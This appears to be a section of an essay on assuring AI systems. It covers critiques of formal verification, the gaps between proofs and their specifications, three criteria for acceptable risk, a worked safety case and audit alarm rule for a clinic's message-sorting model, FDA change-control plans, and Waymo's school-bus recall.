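In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes the main objection, which is that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the physical world. He expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

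Dickson also says the proposal guarantees zero failures, which Martinez Suñe disputes in a reply. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, as a limit on a bridge or a reactor does. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal but does not answer the objection, because a probability calculated from a wrong world model is wrong too.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers can widen the model's ranges where they lack knowledge, and monitor the running system for signs that conditions have moved outside those ranges. At the clinic, an alarm could sound whenever the fridge warmed by more than 0.3 degrees a minute, and a nurse could close the door. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one, engineers write them down where others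 can examine them.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop that drafted the proposal, doubts that anyone can build useful models of this kind for the problems that matter. He complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to show that the idea is feasible, but use the dangers of today's general AI to show that it is important. He also thinks monitoring is pointless for anyone who has a real guarantee. That last point is weak because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is.

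The complaint about domains is stronger. One of Dickson's examples is proving that a new DNA sequence is safe, which might require simulating the human body. Ammann suggests checking only whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, and banning the sequence if so. This rule would also ban some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the check is beyond current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals need centuries of progress in microbiology.

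Ammann does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates because engineers already have good models of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but describes suitable world models as still hard to construct. Systems might learn these models from data, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which the error of a learned model can be measured. The measurement would still depend on the situations in the data. For example, a fridge model learned in a year when nobody left the door open would appear very accurate, but its predictions for an open door would be untested.

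Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas, led by Dalrymple. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this work because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). For the first demonstration, Dalrymple preferred a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. Digital messages have exact formats, so the world model for a firewall can be much simpler than a world model of a patient.

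### Cheaper proofs and the specification problem

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take a huge amount of work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took eleven person-years. Language models have reduced this work. A model can generate a proof, and a small conventional program checks each step and rejects any mistake, so nobody has to trust the model. The model's randomness is useful here because the model can keep generating different proofs until one passes.

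A proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with machine-checked proofs, but one component, an encoder for an encryption method, was still defective because its formal specification did not match the published standard. As a remedy, the paper proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications themselves.

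In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software problems and measured how much the specifications helped Claude Opus 4.8 solve them. About a quarter of the model's repairs that passed every test still had a flaw. The model solved 85% of the problems without a specification and 95% when it had a correct one to prove its work against. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The usual fault in its specifications was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

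Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. Their breakdown implies that fewer than half passed, since 51% of those for solved problems failed, as did 92% of those for unsolved ones. With either figure, a proof based on an unreviewed specification would often have proved too little.

AI can also help people write specifications in less time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which 92% of ratings for time saved by AI-drafted specifications were in the top two categories. People then spend their time checking whether the draft expresses what they want. This check is practical for an encoder because they can compare the draft with a published standard.

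Harm has no such standard. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or definitions specific to one context. Ammann likewise recommends listing states to avoid instead of trying to capture everything people value. For the fridge, the specification only needs a temperature range.

For the clinic's messages, an AI could write the checker program and prove that no message containing "can't breathe" stays in the routine queue. A nurse could review that specification in a minute. A proof that no urgent message stays in that queue would need a formal definition of "urgent", which the nurses cannot supply.

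## Deciding on release and watching the system in use

Nobody can prove that the clinic's system will never leave an urgent message in the routine queue, so the manager has to decide whether to use it, knowing it will miss some. Tests, expert estimates and trials of the safeguards show roughly how much harm to expect. Whether that much harm is acceptable depends on the criterion the clinic adopts.

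### Three criteria for acceptable risk

The simplest criterion is a fixed target rate, such as the contract's limit of 1.5% on missed urgent messages. Aviation has much stricter targets. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a failure so unlikely that engineers do not expect it to happen in the combined service life of all aircraft of one type.

A fixed target suits a statistical system because it allows some wrong outputs, but the test has to be large enough to show that the system meets the target. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident an assessor can be in its safety. If the system's true miss rate is 1%, a test of about 3,200 urgent messages has roughly an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1.5%. Once the system has passed, the supplier has no reason under this criterion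 to improve it, even if an improvement would cost almost nothing.

British safety law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The manager therefore needs to know how much each available safeguard would help, as well as the overall miss rate.

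The tick boxes suggested earlier might take 20 hours to set up and expose ten of the 20 misses each year, preventing about 0.2 serious injuries a year. Under ALARP, the clinic would have to add them even if the model already met the 1.5% limit. A daily skim of the routine queue would take 500 hours a year. If it caught half of the remaining ten misses, it would prevent 0.1 serious injuries a year, or one for every 5,000 hours of work. At €40 an hour, that is €200,000 per injury prevented, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

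ALARP is harder to apply to the model itself. The supplier can always collect more data and retrain, but nobody can say beforehand how much that would help. The clinic can at least record which improvements it considered and why it stopped.

The third criterion, the GAMAB rule, is that the system must be no worse than the people or system it replaces. Applying it requires a measurement of how well the old way worked, which often does not exist. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers commonly compare AI with people or systems that nobody ever formally certified. The comparison also needs more data than testing against a fixed target, because both rates are uncertain. If nurses miss 1.5% of urgent messages and the model misses 1%, and their errors are unrelated, each would have to sort about 6,100 urgent messages for an 80% chance of showing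 that the model is no worse.

Matching human performance may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of accidents caused by human drivers. They also warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale. For example, a model that underestimates a certain symptom could endanger patients at every clinic that uses it, rather than at just one clinic, as a nurse with the same weakness would.

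### Who sets the limit

Engineers can calculate a system's miss rate, but Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice of a tolerable risk a social and political issue that depends on who is exposed to the risk, in this case patients, and who benefits.

The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view of the most capable AI models on 18 November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide these, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament. The report also lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt a deployment. Without these, the government might not learn that a developer had exceeded a threshold, or be able to act if it did.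 The committee can only make recommendations, so its report does not change the law.

The clinic could combine the criteria by treating the nurses' own miss rate of 1.5% as an upper limit and applying ALARP below it.

### A safety case for the clinic

A safety case brings the evidence together in a form that others can check. Usually, the claim is a true-or-false statement, the evidence consists of established facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The clinic's main claim might be that, within the stated limits of use, sorting messages with version 4 of the model is no more dangerous than sorting them by hand. Four smaller claims would support it.

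| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 4 misses at most 1.5% of urgent messages | A random sample limits the rate for similar messages | 62 misses in 6,000 urgent messages from several clinics |
| 2. Nurses sorting by hand miss at least 1.5% | A second nurse can find the first nurse's mistakes | Six misses in 400 urgent messages |
| 3. Staff answer the urgent queue the same day | They have more time than the queue needs | 32 messages expected a day, with time for 50 |
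| 4. The clinic will notice if the system gets worse, and can undo the change | Staff audit the results and can restore sorting by hand | A written audit rule and a practice run |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in this kind of work. They recommend challenging the case with "defeaters", which are stated doubts about any part of it. Before the case is finished, the team must refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

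Claim 2 is the easiest to challenge. Six misses in 400 messages are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and if the nurses miss only 0.6%, the model is probably worse than they are. The clinic needs to check more messages before the model takes over, because afterwards nobody will be sorting by hand.

The step from the four claims to the main one is also open to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. But all four claims could be true while patients were in more danger than before. For example, the model might miss 20 urgent messages a year and the nurses 30, but ten of the model's misses might describe strokes and only two of the nurses'. The team therefore needs a fifth claim, that the model misses no more strokes than the nurses do. But the clinic receives only 40 messages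 describing strokes a year, so even if the model caught them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for strokes would be about 7%.

Claim 1 could fail because the test messages came from other clinics. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement, here 62 misses in 6,000, from the useful claim a team draws from it. A theory has to connect the two, and they find that AI evaluation often lacks one. The clinic's theory is random sampling, which works only if its patients and those at the other clinics write about similar complaints in similar ways. To check, the clinic could run the model silently for three months while nurses continued sorting by hand. The trial would include about 500 of the clinic's own urgent messages and would also improve the estimate for the nurses.

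Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how strongly evidence favours a claim over its opposite. If the supplier's evidence had been only 50 urgent messages without a miss, it would favour a miss rate of 1% over 2% by less than two to one.

The supplier might also change the model without notice, so claim 1 names version 4 and the contract has to forbid unannounced changes.

A case can survive all these attacks and still address the wrong risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is one of three ways AI assurance might go wrong. They attribute the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in working out what the system must do to be safe, and none to a failure to check the finished software against its requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. The clinic's table omits the patient with severe chest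 pain who fills in the web form instead of calling an ambulance, although the hazard analysis found that danger.

The other two ways are inadequate techniques and poor communication with the public. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave give very low confidence. Their view is too pessimistic for a limit as modest as 1.5%. The clinic could tell the public on the web form that a computer sorts the messages and may leave an urgent one waiting.

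### Deduction and statistics

*A Structured Approach*, published in January 2026, argues that AI shifts the reasoning in a safety case from deduction towards comparison and statistics. In a classical case, engineers divide the main claim into claims about components and support these with design checks, test coverage and proofs. Many AI systems have no fixed set of correct answers to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than some baseline, or use substitutes such as agreement among experts.

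A case can combine statistics with the deduction that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, although the two seem to conflict. If the model misses at most 1.5% of urgent messages and the nurses miss at least 1.5%, we can deduce that the model misses no larger a share than the nurses do. Statistics are needed only to support the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar combination, in which inductive arguments support the assumptions of a deductive one. This structure works as well for a model with random outputs as for a deterministic one.

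They also explain why some arguments are stronger than statistical ones. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material, which is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, the clinic can argue that the model cannot missort messages from patients who have just left hospital, because it never sorts those messages.

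Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting a case is harder to meet because it requires an argument so strong that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. The clinic's team can easily think of some, such as a new illness or an unfamiliar way of describing a stroke. The team can accept these as remaining risks, but then the clinic has to watch for them and be ready to reverse its decision.

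### A rule for raising the alarm

Bloomfield and Rushby advise people who approve a system to consider how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it. The clinic can go back to sorting by hand, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw them, because other people will have copies. The parliamentary committee treats the weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

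Claim 4 depends on how quickly the clinic would notice a problem. Suppose its staff review every 500 urgent messages, about three months' worth, and count how many the system had put in the routine queue. They raise an alarm if they find ten or more. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of an alarm is:

**P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(500, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ**, summed from k = 0 to 9.

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from 500. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

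| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at a miss rate of 1% | Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 misses in 500 | 13% | 78% |
| **10 misses in 500** | **3%** | **54%** |
| 12 misses in 500 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 29 misses in 2,000 | 3% | 97% |

With the alarm set at ten, the clinic would have about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of four audits. But if the miss rate doubled, the first audit would fail to detect the change 46% of the time, and the first two would both fail 21% of the time. The clinic would need an average of 1.8 audits, or five and a half months, to detect it. In that time it would miss about nine more urgent messages than at the old rate, which would cause an average of about 0.18 serious injuries.

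The clinic cannot remove this weakness by changing the threshold, because a lower one catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms. A larger audit would catch more changes with fewer false alarms, but the clinic takes a year to receive 2,000 urgent messages. It could collect that many in three months by sharing results with three similar clinics that use the same version, although it might then overlook a change that affected only its own patients.

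The figures also assume that staff recognise every urgent message they come across in the routine queue. If they overlooked a fifth of the misses, a rise to 2% would look like a rise to 1.6%, and the chance of an alarm would fall from 54% to about 28%.

An alarm does not prove that the system has changed. If the rate doubled in one quarter out of ten and otherwise stayed at 1%, about a third of the alarms would be false. The manager should first check whether the supplier has changed anything and have a nurse read the missed messages to see what they have in common. If most of them concern one symptom, a simple rule can send messages about that symptom to a nurse while the supplier investigates.

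Sudden failures need a separate rule, which raises an alarm when staff find three or more misses in one day. The clinic receives about eight urgent messages each working day, so at a miss rate of 1% this would happen by chance only about once in 74 years. If a faulty update made the system miss half of all urgent messages, the chance of an alarm on the first day would be 86% if staff found every miss that day, and 32% if they found only half.

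### Updates agreed in advance

Planned updates also need rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before the maker of a medical device introduces a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new submission each time.

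The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with limits the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The updated device must generally keep the same intended use.

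A plan for the clinic's system might allow the supplier to retrain the model on recent messages every six months. Each new version would have to miss no more than 1.5% of urgent messages, meet the separate limit for strokes, and catch every message about a possible stroke that the previous version caught. The plan would not cover handling children's messages or drafting replies, so the supplier would have to apply again to add either.

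The plan suits learned components because the regulator approves a procedure for changing the model as well as one fixed version. But a poor model can still pass the test by luck. If a supplier trained 20 versions that each missed exactly 1.5%, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a fresh test set for the version the supplier chooses.

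Small increases in the miss rate can also add up. If the plan allowed each update to raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, five updates could raise it from 1% to 2%. Comparing each version with the original, or setting a fixed limit on the miss rate, prevents this. The plan covers only the supplier's changes, so the clinic still needs its audits to detect changes in what patients write.

### Waymo and the school buses

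Waymo had to fix a dangerous behaviour in driverless taxis that were already on the road. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the taxis came to drive past such buses.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The danger came from the interaction between the two features, and no part had broken.

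Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They wrote an update so that the cars would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

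NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the update.

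Waymo believed that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), but Austin's school district wrote that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. The district eventually documented 19 violations.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The school district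 reported another incident two days later.

The update may have repaired the fault Waymo had found, since the car did stop and ask for help. The behaviour then recurred through a person who was supposed to be a safeguard. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The agency will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

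The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. To judge the change properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The public cannot make even a rough comparison because, according to Bot Mutiny, the total number of incidents is hidden.

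Waymo also says it has had no citations since March. This is weak evidence that the incidents have stopped, because police do not see every violation and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

### What counts as a defect and a remedy

In its recall report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected systems had the defect. All the cars ran the same software, so they all had the same tendency to pass school buses illegally in certain circumstances, and a car could have this defect without ever having done so.

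In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors trucks, a US federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. The government did not have to identify the engineering cause. A regulator can therefore treat an AI system's record on the road as evidence of a defect, even if nobody can find a fault in the model. The court did not say how many failures are significant, because that depends on the circumstances, including how dangerous the failure is.

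What counts as a remedy depends on how one defines the defect. If the defect was the conflict between two features, Waymo could remedy it by changing their priority, and an engineer could check the change in the software. If the defect was driving past stopped school buses, the January incident counts against the remedy, even though a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The second definition is better for safety, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move.

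Under that definition, "improved" is too weak a standard, though it would be unrealistic to require that no car ever pass a stopped school bus again. A remedy should specify a maximum rate of violations and include evidence that the system meets it. By the rule of three, if the cars encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If each of the 2,895 cars met one such bus a week, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in just over a week. Someone would have to check the recordings, but the company could collect this evidence much faster than the clinic could.

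Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers would set a very low standard here. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were not Waymo's. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal however many drivers do it, and Waymo decided on a recall after considering how often people do.

A company can also remove the hazard temporarily by restricting where its system operates. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026. It tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving because they could enter closed construction zones. NHTSA recorded that the final remedy was still under development in both cases, and it asked Waymo to describe the one for flooded roads. For school buses, Waymo could similarly have kept its cars off bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it could show a low enough rate.

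The clinic can put the same approach in its contract. Suppose the clinic receives 100 urgent messages about chest tightness a year, and an audit finds that the system often misses them. An ordinary program would send every message about chest tightness to a nurse while the supplier retrained the model. This restriction would end once the new version had sorted 100 of the urgent messages without a miss, which would put its miss rate for these messages below about 3%. If the clinic used only its own patients' messages, it would have to keep the restriction for a year.
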